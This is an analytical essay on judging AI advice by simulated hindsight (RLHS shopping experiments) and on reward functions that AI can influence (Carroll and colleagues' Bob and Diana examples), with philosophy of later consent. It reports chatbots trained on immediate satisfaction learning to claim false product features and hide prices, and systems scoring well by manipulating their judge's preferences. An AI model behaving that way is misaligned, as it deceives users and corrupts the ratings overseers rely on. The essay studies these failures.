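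With γ = 0.9 and rewards from −1 to 1, the bound is about 6.3 at N = 10 and 0.09 at N = 50. Suppose the true gap is 1 and β is 1, so that an evaluator who saw everything would pick the better option 73% of the time. The theorem guarantees that an evaluator who sees 50 steps would pick it between 71% and 75% of the time, but with 10 steps the guaranteed range is 0.5% to 99.9%. These are worst-case limits, and one step of hindsight may be enough when nearly all of the consequences come early, as with a television that lacks a feature. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary immediate feedback as the case N = 0, where the bound is 18 out of a largest possible gap of 20.

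The bound accounts for the error from stopping a simulation early but not for mistakes by the world model. A longer simulation reduces the first kind of error but gives the world model more steps in which to go wrong, so fifty simulated steps of somebody's life might well be a worse guide than ten. The bound also depends on the evaluator adding up the past correctly. In the first preprint, Liang and colleagues explicitly assumed that the person can accurately estimate all rewards received so far.

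In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict chains of events that might follow from a piece of advice. Of the errors they identified in those chains, 71.6% were failures of cause and effect, 16.2% were logical inconsistencies and only 1.4% were factual errors. Most of the errors were in the links between events, so longer chains, which have more links, probably give a simulator like this more chances to go wrong.

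### From reply to rating

The experiments use shopping advice, and the procedure has five steps.

1. **Reply.** The assistant being trained, either Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, talks to a simulated customer played by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the lowest price.
2. **Simulated decision.** The customer chooses to buy option A, B or C, or nothing. It reasons in writing first, and the researchers then take the option to which the model gives the highest probability.
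3. **Simulated outcome.** The world model supplies the result, for example that the television has only 4K resolution.
4. **Rating.** The customer goes through this in two stores and picks the one whose chatbot gave better service, knowing what came of both visits.
5. **Training.** The researchers update the assistant using 10,000 of these comparisons.

The researchers compared this with the ordinary method, which skips step 3, so the customer picks a store right after deciding what to buy. Both methods use an AI evaluator in place of people. The researchers also tried two main kinds of training. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reward model learns from the comparisons and scores new replies as the assistant produces them. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the assistant learns directly from the fixed set of comparisons.

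The three settings are an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each has ten categories, such as refrigerators, Japanese restaurants or data science courses. Each item has eight attributes that can be good, bad or unspecified, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions per category. The chatbot has the item descriptions, which the customer cannot see. The detailed results below come from the marketplace.

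*Partial hindsight* gives the customer limited information, mainly whether the item they bought meets the requirement, while *oracle hindsight* gives them all the information, including about the items they passed over. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where people rarely find out about the products they didn't buy.

### What hindsight changed in simulation

Liang and colleagues measured a true utility for each customer. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an item without the required feature scores −1, and buying one with the feature scores 1. If the customer also cares about price, buying an item with the feature instead scores the price of the cheapest such item divided by the price paid. The table gives averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to the same −1 to 1 scale.

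| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | +0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | +0.23 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed, since no customer can score below −1. Yet customers were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. The score of +0.18 is better than it looks, because the maximum is below 1. In some scenarios no item qualifies, and the best possible result is to buy nothing.

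The chatbot trained on immediate feedback scores much higher on satisfaction, which is a problem for anyone who wants a company to judge replies after simulated consequences instead.

The researchers tested whether the world model has to be good by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which predicts outcomes less accurately. Under PPO, utility was +0.12 with the smaller model and +0.18 with the larger one. This is decent evidence that a mediocre world model is enough, at least in this setting. Liang and colleagues also expect the method to improve as AI does, because a more capable world model would give the evaluator better information and wouldn't have to share human values.

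It is less clear how much the world model had to predict. In the first preprint, Liang and colleagues described the outcome shown to the customer as ground truth information supplied by the system. Later versions describe the same step as a simulation by the world model, and the main figures are identical. Either way, the task is to determine whether a product has a particular feature, and the answer is usually in the product data. Predicting how someone's sister will take an angry message is much harder, so the loss from using a weak model may not be as small for personal advice.

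The effects of training did spread beyond shopping. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers to questions that invite false ones, the assistants trained with partial hindsight did better than the original models and those trained on immediate feedback did worse. Liang and colleagues found something similar on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content:

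| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After immediate feedback | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| After partial hindsight | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

On question answering and summaries, the model trained on hindsight feedback scored only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the original, and most of the gap between the two trained models arose because immediate feedback made the other one worse. In a test of judgement about the proper use of personal information, hindsight feedback raised the model's correlation with the benchmark from 0.615 to 0.664, while immediate feedback lowered it to 0.603, even though none of the training data concerned privacy. Hindsight feedback therefore seems to have made the models slightly more truthful in general, but the more striking result is that training on shoppers' immediate satisfaction made a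 model less truthful on other tasks.

### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping scenario with an assigned requirement. Half consulted a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained on partial hindsight. They could ask about the feature or the price, and the chatbot gave answers that the researchers had generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, each person rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

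| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. Afterwards, the first chatbot's ratings fell by more than a point, while the second's stayed the same. The first chatbot had given false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the second in none. People's immediate ratings of the second chatbot also correlated with how well they had done, but their immediate ratings of the first showed no significant correlation. This is the best evidence in the paper, because real people judged the chatbots and the differences are large. It also partly answers the worry about satisfaction, since the honest chatbot's immediate ratings were almost as high as the other's.

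The stakes were very low, however. Participants spent about five minutes on the task, earned $1.10 and received no product. Moments after deciding, they learned whether the product met a requirement the researchers had given them, so they didn't have to work out whether they were glad they had bought it.

A second study checked whether the simulated customer behaves like a person. Thirty people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the AI evaluator agreed with the majority on the better store in all ten. Its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. These results are encouraging for shopping, but a perfect score on ten cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%. They also don't show how accurate user simulators are on harder questions.

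### Advice that the outcome doesn't expose

Buyers learned whether they had bought the right thing, but people who decided not to buy learned nothing further. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that no television in the shop has 8K when one of them does. The customer buys nothing and scores 0 instead of 1. That loss is as large as the loss from buying an unsuitable television when nothing suitable is available, but the customer never discovers it and so has no reason to rate the chatbot lower. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained would escape low ratings in the same way.

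A chatbot that told everybody to buy nothing would have a true utility of 0 and no returned items, which is better on both measures than the human-study results of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The RLHS chatbot did better than that, with a utility of 0.43. In training, the comparison between two stores also gives some protection against this behavior, because a store that wrongly turns the customer away can lose to one that sells them what they need. But if both stores turn the customer away, the outcome doesn't show that either was wrong.

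Partial hindsight can also miss harm to people who do buy. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, but option A cost $950 and option B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only option A met the requirement and didn't mention option B's racks or price. The customer bought option A, and on delivery would have found that the racks adjust as promised. The purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, so the loss is hard to notice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices, because the customer never observes the other items.

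Oracle hindsight fixes both problems in principle, since the customer finds out about every item. In the simulations, it raised utility by only 0.05 or 0.06 over partial hindsight. It would be far harder to provide outside a shop. If a chatbot talked someone out of a job offer, that person would need to see a simulation of the years in that job, with no equivalent of a product listing to check the simulation against.

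Hindsight also rewards good results however the chatbot brings them about. In the formal model, the AI aims to influence the person's state of mind so that their later rewards are as high as possible. A false story that scares a customer away from a bad television does this as well as a true one. Farquhar and colleagues raise a related objection. RLHS keeps the reply away from the world model, but the simulated customer, like the frozen copy in their loan task, has to read it to decide anything. A reply can therefore still score higher by pushing the customer towards whatever the simulation rewards.

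### An evaluator who has read the reply

The hardest problem for the argument is that the rating still depends on the reply, even when the outcome is separated from it. The evaluator rates the service on both the outcome and the conversation. When the simulated customer chooses between two stores, the prompt includes both dialogues in full.

This hardly matters in the television example, because a customer who needs 8K and gets 4K will be annoyed even if the chatbot was charming. It does matter for the angry message to the sister. The user sends an angry message after either reply A or the persuasive reply C. A world model that hasn't received the reply has the same action and circumstances to work from in both cases, so it predicts the same outcome, say that the sister stops calling. The user who got reply A regrets it, while the user who got reply C thinks "good riddance". Their ratings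 differ only because of what the evaluator remembers of the conversation, and simulating more steps would not remove that difference.

The proof excludes this case by assumption. In the first preprint, Liang and colleagues treated the preferences θ as constant, so the AI can change what people believe and do but not how much a given outcome is worth to them. They also assumed that people judge their past rewards accurately, which the user with the false story about the sister does not. The argument therefore covers manipulated predictions, as when the television turns out not to have 8K. It doesn't cover false beliefs that no outcome contradicts, or replies that change what the user values, which are the starting point of the next view.

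Other research gives reason to doubt that evaluators keep a stable view of their own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, so that they appeared to have preferred the one they had rejected. People missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. They detected almost all swaps when their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt, but missed more than half when Wu removed it. Under explicit social pressure, they nearly always complied. The experiments tested swapped answers, not persuasive advice, so they don't show how often a reply like C would persuade an evaluator. But they make it risky to assume that the evaluator will judge the outcome by the same standards as before the conversation.

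A developer could hide the conversation and show the evaluator only the decision and its outcome. Replies A and C would then get the same low rating. But the evaluator could no longer tell bad advice from bad luck, or penalize the chatbot that lied to persuade the customer to buy the right television.

### Simulated hindsight as a reranker

In RLHS, Liang and colleagues used the ratings to train the assistant, not to choose among replies in a live conversation. The same procedure would also work for reranking. For each candidate reply, the system would simulate what the user does after reading it, simulate the result without the reply in the prompt, and then have a simulated user rate the reply in light of that result. A reply with an exciting false promise would not get a higher rating for the excitement, because the promise doesn't affect the simulated result.

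Each candidate takes three model calls. With N = 4, that makes up to 12 calls on top of the four drafts, whereas the reranker at Chai Research ran a small scorer four times. A single simulated future also depends a lot on luck, and averaging ten futures for each reply would take about 120 calls. Different candidates can run in parallel, but the decision, the outcome and the rating must run in order, so the user waits for at least three calls after the drafts are ready.

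That delay matters in a chat, because even one extra second shortened conversations at Chai Research. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, studied rerankers that simulate the rest of a conversation. Using a language model to simulate one conversation takes a few seconds, and they cite an earlier system that needed 740 seconds of search per turn to plan reasonably well. Models have become faster since then, but a search that long would still need to be much faster to be usable.

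There are several ways to reduce the computation that simulation requires. In RLHS, the simulated result depends on what the user does and not on what the reply said, so replies that lead to the same action can share a result. If the user can only buy one of three televisions or buy nothing, the system needs at most four results, however many replies it considers. Sharing results would also make the comparison fairer, because replies that lead to the same action would not get different scores by chance. *R-WoM* (2025), a system for agents that operate computers, simulates proposed actions only if a model first finds that they differ in substance. Under that rule, four drafts that all recommend option A in slightly different words wouldn't need any simulation.

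Chen and colleagues removed the language model from the simulation. Their method, SCOPE, represents each conversation as a point in a mathematical space where similar conversations lie close together. A small model, trained on past conversations, predicts where each candidate reply would move that point over the next few turns, and another small model predicts the reward along the way. SCOPE plans about 70 times faster than methods that simulate the conversation with a language model. However, its rewards measure qualities such as engagement and safety within the conversation. Learning to predict hindsight ratings this way would need data about what happened after the chat ended.

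Reranking by simulated results exists outside of advice. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), an agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each one, and the agent carries out the action whose predicted observation scores highest. This is reranking in the strict sense because the agent never changes. But the method scores the state of a task, and there is no person whose opinion might shift. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) is closer to chat. It simulates how a dialogue would continue after each candidate reply and scores the results, but it then uses the best and worst replies as a training pair.

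Among systems that advise people, the one by Sun and colleagues comes closest to this approach. It simulates consequences while the user waits, then rewrites the reply instead of choosing among several. It predicts events that might follow the reply, selects the likely and serious ones, estimates how affected groups would fare, and gives the results to the chatbot as feedback. In one test, an engineer asks for software that detects emissions tests and changes the engine's behaviour to pass them. The original reply explained how to build it. After the simulation predicted investigations and public outrage, the revised reply advised strongly against building it.

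Sun and colleagues compared their rewritten replies with ordinary best-of-N on 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks, using a 13-billion-parameter model without safety training. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the rewritten reply 95%, 77% and 52% of the time. It judged the text, not real consequences, so this shows only that simulation makes replies look safer. The 52% came from a benchmark full of long fictional stories meant to disguise harmful requests. Sun and colleagues think the stories interfered with the predictions, because their simulator receives the user's message as well as the reply. If so, this supports Liang and colleagues' decision to keep the conversation out of the world model.

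No one appears to have published a test that reranks advice to people by simulated hindsight ratings. The version that needs the least compute would be easy to try, because PPO training with RLHS already produces a reward model that predicts which reply a customer would prefer in hindsight. A developer could score each reply with one quick pass through this model and no simulation. But the model's input includes the reply and nothing about the outcome. It has to infer from the wording alone whether option A really has 8K, much as the customer does, so a confident lie might get a high score from both.

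## The view that later judgement rewards influence over the judge

Liang and colleagues could prove that simulated hindsight resists false promises partly because they held the user's preferences fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They ask what an AI system should do for people whose preferences change, partly because of the system's actions. If a person judges the system later, it can score well by changing what that person will prefer by then.

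### A judge who can change

The usual model of an AI agent has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind when evaluating things. It includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's evaluation, so it is broader than Liang and colleagues' θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times.

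Their main example is Bob, who uses an AI system that can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Seeing the theories turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score each step like this:

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

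Each version of Bob holds these views about every step, including steps at which Bob is in the other state of mind. Natural Bob doesn't want to receive conspiracy theories even if he later comes to believe them, while influenced Bob wants to keep receiving them even if he stops believing them. No course of action is best for both, so a developer has to choose which version's scores to use.

One choice is to let the person at the end judge everything. Over H steps, the system then maximises

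R(step 1; θ_end) + R(step 2; θ_end) + … + R(step H; θ_end)

where θ_end is the person's state of mind after the last step. Carroll and colleagues call this the final reward objective. The case for it is the usual case for hindsight, that people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined over time.

With a single step, leaving Bob alone gets a score of 10 from natural Bob, and showing him conspiracy theories gets 100 from influenced Bob. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob's −100 never enters the calculation, so changing it to minus a million would make no difference. Over five steps, the totals are 500 for influence and 50 for leaving him alone.

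Adding up Bob's reactions as they occur protects him slightly more than letting the final Bob judge, because natural Bob's −100 counts once, at the first step. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Influence scores higher only from the third step, when the totals are 100 and 30. A system that looks only one or two steps ahead would therefore leave natural Bob alone. Short-sightedness doesn't help when the final Bob judges, so on this one point the later judgement is worse than the immediate reaction it is meant to replace. Carroll and colleagues describe the final judge as "carte blanche" for influence.

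A system can also exploit the timing of the judgement. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but dislikes the life once he has it. An assistant can push him into poetry, and his ambition returns when the pushing stops. If Derek judges the assistant at the end, its best policy is to push him at every step except the last, because he will then be ambitious again and approve of all the poetry that made him unhappy.

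The final judge does get some cases right. In another example, clickbait briefly pleases a reader but leaves them disillusioned with the whole service. That reader would judge harshly, so the best policy is to show ordinary news. Cases like this make hindsight attractive, but later judgement fails when bad treatment makes the judge more lenient rather than harsher.

Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples, which prove only that such failures are possible. They have no data on how often real people resemble Bob. A critic could also object that one Bob's 100 and another Bob's 10 are on different scales and can't be meaningfully compared. Carroll and colleagues partly share this doubt, but a reranker that scores replies by predicted later ratings makes the comparison anyway. In the angry-message example, it ranks reply C (8) above reply B (7), although the two scores come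 from users with different beliefs about the sister.

### Ordinary RLHF as a final judge

Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots already resembles the final reward objective. In RLHF, an annotator rates a reply after reading it, so the reply has already influenced the person judging it. Flattery, an air of authority and the omission of awkward facts can all improve the rating.

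To make the comparison exact, they treat each token (a word or part of a word) as one step. The annotator starts each reply in the same state of mind, which changes slightly with every token, and scores the whole reply from the final state. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change, and offer another reading in which one step is a whole turn of the conversation and RLHF is short-sighted. Sycophancy fits either reading. Training a chatbot on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation would match the final judge most closely.

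In RLHF, the annotator is often not the user. In that case, training rewards a model for influencing annotators, and the model's effect on users may be different. Reranking replies by the user's predicted later verdict fits the final reward objective more closely, because the person the reply influences is also the judge, provided the influence lasts until the verdict.

### An ideal judge

A developer could instead pick one version of the person and let that version judge everything. One candidate is the judge in Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Reflective endorsement is a related but more modest standard that requires only adequate time and information.

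Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if someone can pick a judge whose verdicts lead to good behaviour, but they doubt anyone can in complicated settings. Natural Bob looks like the right judge of conspiracy theories, but choosing him is a moral decision that the mathematics doesn't determine.

The ideal judge's verdicts are also hard to get. A developer could try to infer them from real people's ratings, which requires a correct model of the mistakes those people make, or try to put a real person into the ideal state, which for Firth would involve omniscience. Carroll and colleagues consider both unrealistic. Christiano's judge, who thinks for a few hours at their own desk, is much easier to find. But the more a judge resembles an ordinary user who has read the reply, the more easily the reply can influence them.

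Fixing the judge doesn't rule out harmful influence. If ambitious Derek is always the judge, the assistant should keep him writing poetry permanently, even though the Derek living that life is miserable. Carroll and colleagues also consider judging by the person as they would have developed without the AI, but this has the same problem in Derek's case.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Everyone in these examples either is deceived or ends up unhappy, but Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that later judgement can go wrong without any deception.

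Elizabeth Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, starts with a harmless case. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. The reasoning seems to rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that you won't then be worse informed or a worse judge of value.

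Her main counterexample is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby.

1. If she has the baby now, she will love the child and be glad that she had it.
2. Her gladness will be reasonable, and it won't depend on any false belief.
3. She should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

If all three are true, the principle is false. Harman's explanation is that it can be reasonable to prefer something at one time and not at another. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change, so it makes sense to defer to a better-informed future self about facts. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom one loves, and the mother loves a child whom the girl does not yet have.

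The mother in Harman's example is clear-headed and well informed, and nobody has manipulated her. Harman deliberately leaves out easy cases, such as a drug that makes people delighted with terrible choices. Giving the mother more time or more facts would not make her gladness a reason for the girl to conceive.

A natural objection is that the girl would be glad either way, because if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, she would love that child too. So perhaps she should choose whichever option she would be *more* glad about. A reranker chooses the same way when it picks the response with the highest predicted later rating.

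Harman answers with another case. Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would soon find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel mild satisfaction at having been sensible. She would therefore approve more strongly of the worse choice, because love for a child is a stronger feeling than satisfaction at having been prudent.

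It is less clear how far this applies to advice from a chatbot. Harman's most convincing cases depend on love for a particular child, and she mentions the objection that the principle might fail only in such cases. She answers that once the general principle is shown to be false, there is no reason to believe it holds in the remaining cases. This seems hasty, because a rule with known exceptions can still work well elsewhere.

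Harman herself still accepts later gladness as evidence. Usually, she thinks, people are glad they did something because it was the better choice, as with the paper. She lists some conditions that cancel the evidence:

- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would come from misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for or attachment to someone.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

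The last condition helps to explain another of Harman's examples, in which someone considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. At present, they like their habit of challenging authority and don't mind being lazy. Joining would make them tough and respectful of authority, and they would come to value those traits. Harman thinks this later approval is a poor reason to join.

None of these conditions normally applies to buying a television, so a hindsight rating is good evidence there. They are much more likely to apply when a chatbot advises someone to leave a partner, change career or join a religion, so later approval is least reliable for advice about major decisions like these. A user who has grown attached to a companion chatbot might also be glad of the advice that encouraged the attachment.

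### Consent that the act itself produced

Philosophers met a similar problem in debates about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Carter (1974), in *A justification of paternalism*, argued that such interference needs justifying only when it overrides a person's right to do what they were about to do. She argued that the key to justifying it is the person's consent, which can come before or after the interference.

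Carter (1977) developed the theory in *Justifying Paternalism*. Van De Veer (1979), a critic, writes in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* that Carter's conditions allow for explicit consent before or after the act, or a disposition to consent when asked or given a relevant fact. So if you drag a stranger off an unsafe bridge and they accept it once you explain the danger, their later consent can justify what you did.

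Carter argued in her 1974 thesis that later consent does not justify an interference if someone gained it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or if it depends on missing information or a logical error. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) describes a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting afterwards to whatever he does to them. Without an exception for such cases, he could justify anything he did to them.

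Carter's exceptions apply directly to reply C, because the user's later approval depends on missing information about the sister. A reply that mentioned only facts but gradually taught the user to care less about family would be harder to classify, because it depends on what "warping" means.

Eric Chwang defends later consent against Carter's critics, but he separates it from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river and, unknown to both of you, a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad it happened and still demand that the prankster pay for the bag. For Chwang, consenting to something means minding it so little that you give up any claim to compensation. On this view, wanting something is neither necessary nor sufficient for consenting to it.

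A hindsight rating is closer to gladness than to consent in Chwang's sense. If a chatbot tells a customer a false story that scares them out of buying a bad television, the customer may be glad they didn't buy it and still object to the lie. A single rating of how they now feel about the reply combines both reactions.

The same question arises about nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options appear. Carroll and colleagues describe a standard proposed in 2019 by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudging. Under this standard, a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that they are better off. If the nudge changes the person's preferences, the standard relies on the new ones. In 2022 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew pointed out that this can mislead if the nudge manipulated the person into those preferences.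 Influenced Bob, for example, would say that he is much better off.

### Teaching and therapy also change the judge

The best reply is that some of the most valuable things people do for each other change how the other person judges. A good teacher gives students new standards, and the students then judge the teacher by them. A therapy patient may come to see their old habits as a mistake. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Chwang observes that almost all successful parents restrict their children and instil the values that later lead the children to appreciate the restrictions. He thinks brainwashing is plainly cheating and normal child rearing plainly isn't.

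So it would be a mistake to discard every later judgement that the reply helped to form. But good influence is hard to tell from bad, and Carroll and colleagues argue that ratings alone cannot do it. They imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100, even for times when she is tired.

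Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and so are the rules for moving between the two states. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. Yet any formula that uses only the scores and the rules must recommend the same action in both cases. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since it might be paternalistic, but they argue that the scores and rules leave out whatever separates the two cases.

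One could object that the model is incomplete, and that a better one would include facts such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that developers could identify and collect every relevant fact. Adding such facts would also mean no longer scoring replies by later ratings alone. If therapy and indoctrination both leave people satisfied, no number of later ratings can distinguish them, so someone has to examine what the reply did to the person and how.

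### Tests for good influence

The simplest test is to ask for the person's consent before the influence happens. Natural Bob would refuse the conspiracy theories, and the system would have to respect that. This test also lets people set limits on their own later choices. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

But the person's earlier judgement may be wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first asks, he will consent to being shown more conspiracy theories. If he later drifts back to his natural state, a system that follows his original wishes would try to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that optimises for his initial wishes would encourage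 those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

People also can't always foresee what they are agreeing to, as when Derek asks for help becoming a poet. Chwang points out that someone who can brainwash you into consenting afterwards can also do so beforehand. A chatbot that talks with a user for weeks has many chances to shape what that user will agree to next.

Another test is disclosure, which means telling the person how the reply is meant to influence them and what it leaves out, then seeing whether they still approve. Carter's exception for missing information is a similar test applied afterwards. Disclosure probably catches reply C, because the user would likely withdraw their approval once they learned that the story about their sister was false.

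Disclosure doesn't work in every case. Influenced Bob approves of the influence itself, so he could learn exactly what the system did to him and still be pleased. Tired Diana has the opposite problem, because she could hear an accurate account of how the nudge will make her feel and still refuse it. Disclosure before the influence is a better-informed kind of prior consent and has most of the same faults.

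Chwang's own answer is to examine how the act led to the consent. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing the person's reasoning, whereas a pedestrian pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still use their own reasoning to decide afterwards whether to accept the intervention. Because this test depends on what happened between the act and the approval, it could give different results for Bob and Diana even though their scores are identical.

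Chwang admits that he leaves the boundary vague, and persuasion by text is a borderline case. Reply C gives the user a false premise to reason from, so it doesn't bypass the user's reasoning. Flattery, repetition and careful selection of true facts also work partly through reasoning and partly by bypassing it. To use this test, a developer would need a list of forbidden methods and a reliable way to spot them in a reply.

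Pettigrew proposed a stricter standard for nudges, which requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Bob's conversion fails this test because natural Bob objects. Diana's workout seems to fail too, because tired Diana objects, so the test rules out some influence that many people would welcome.

It can also be unclear which earlier self to ask. In one of Chwang's examples, someone says no while sober and then, a day later, says yes while drunk. The most recent answer is not the one to trust. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested relying on the decision that the person made most voluntarily. Chwang questions this by imagining a creature that loves its red hat and is confused for all but five minutes of its life. In those five minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders you never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang isn't sure whether you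 should obey. The same problem arises for reflective endorsement, which gives priority to the moments when a person thinks best. Children raise a further difficulty because they often have no earlier opinion for the later one to agree with.

Harman discusses the principle that you should do something if you would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. This compares two possible futures instead of an earlier and a later self. A reranker could apply the principle by predicting the user's verdict with and without a given reply. The principle doesn't endorse converting Bob, since if left unconverted, he would not regret it. But it gives no advice when people would be glad either way, which is common with major decisions. Harman leaves open whether the principle is true.

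**Agreement among all possible selves.** Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and concluded that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious ones is their own proposal. A policy π, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation, is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ) for every reachable θ

where EU(π; θ) is the expected total score of the policy in the eyes of the self with state of mind θ. In other words, every version of the person that the system could bring about has to think the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call the whole rule ParetoUD.

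The rule permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The Taylor who becomes a cook prefers cooking and the Taylor who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the Taylor who is stuck that staying stuck is the worst result, so the rule allows the AI system to encourage either choice. The rule also avoids weighing one self's scores against another's, because it compares each self's score only with that same self's score for inaction.

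Passing this test makes the system less useful, because it has to leave Diana on the couch as well as leaving Bob alone. Even a 1% chance of a nudge fails, because it lowers tired Diana's average score from 10 to 8.9. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. They suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

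Oddly, the rule also gives a veto to people who would exist only if the system misbehaved, because "reachable" means reachable under some policy, including a manipulative one. Suppose a chatbot could show natural Bob a good article about how conspiracy theories spread. Natural Bob would like it, but influenced Bob would hate it, and his objection alone would block it. A system that could turn its user into more kinds of people is therefore subject to more vetoes.

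A chatbot also needs a definition of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is hard to define. In their clickbait example they treat ordinary news as the default, but call that choice somewhat arbitrary. For a reranker, a reasonable default might be to show one of the drafts at random. In the angry-message example, reply B, which advises waiting a day, would then have to satisfy the user that reply C could have created. That user is glad of the quarrel and would probably veto reply B.

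## The view that the judge must be one the reply cannot affect

ParetoUD, the cautious rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues, gives a veto to every self that a system could create. A simpler rule is to let one person whom the replies can't influence judge them all. In the angry-message example, the scorer would then use the last column of the table, where reply C gets a 2 and reply B wins with a 7. The story might still persuade a user who read it, but it would no longer help reply C get chosen.

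A reply normally affects the later verdict along two routes:

- reply → user's state of mind → verdict
- reply → what the user does → what happens → verdict

A judge should react to what happens, so the proposal allows the reply to affect the judgment by changing events, but not by changing the judge's state of mind. These two effects are hard to separate, because a user's state of mind also affects what they do.

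Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give a test for whether cutting a causal link removes an incentive. A system can have a control incentive over something, such as a user's opinions, only if its decision can change that thing and the change can affect its score. In a diagram where arrows stand for causes, this means a chain of arrows must run from the decision through the opinions to the score. Breaking the chain on either side of the opinions removes the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues use the same test in their proof about MONA.

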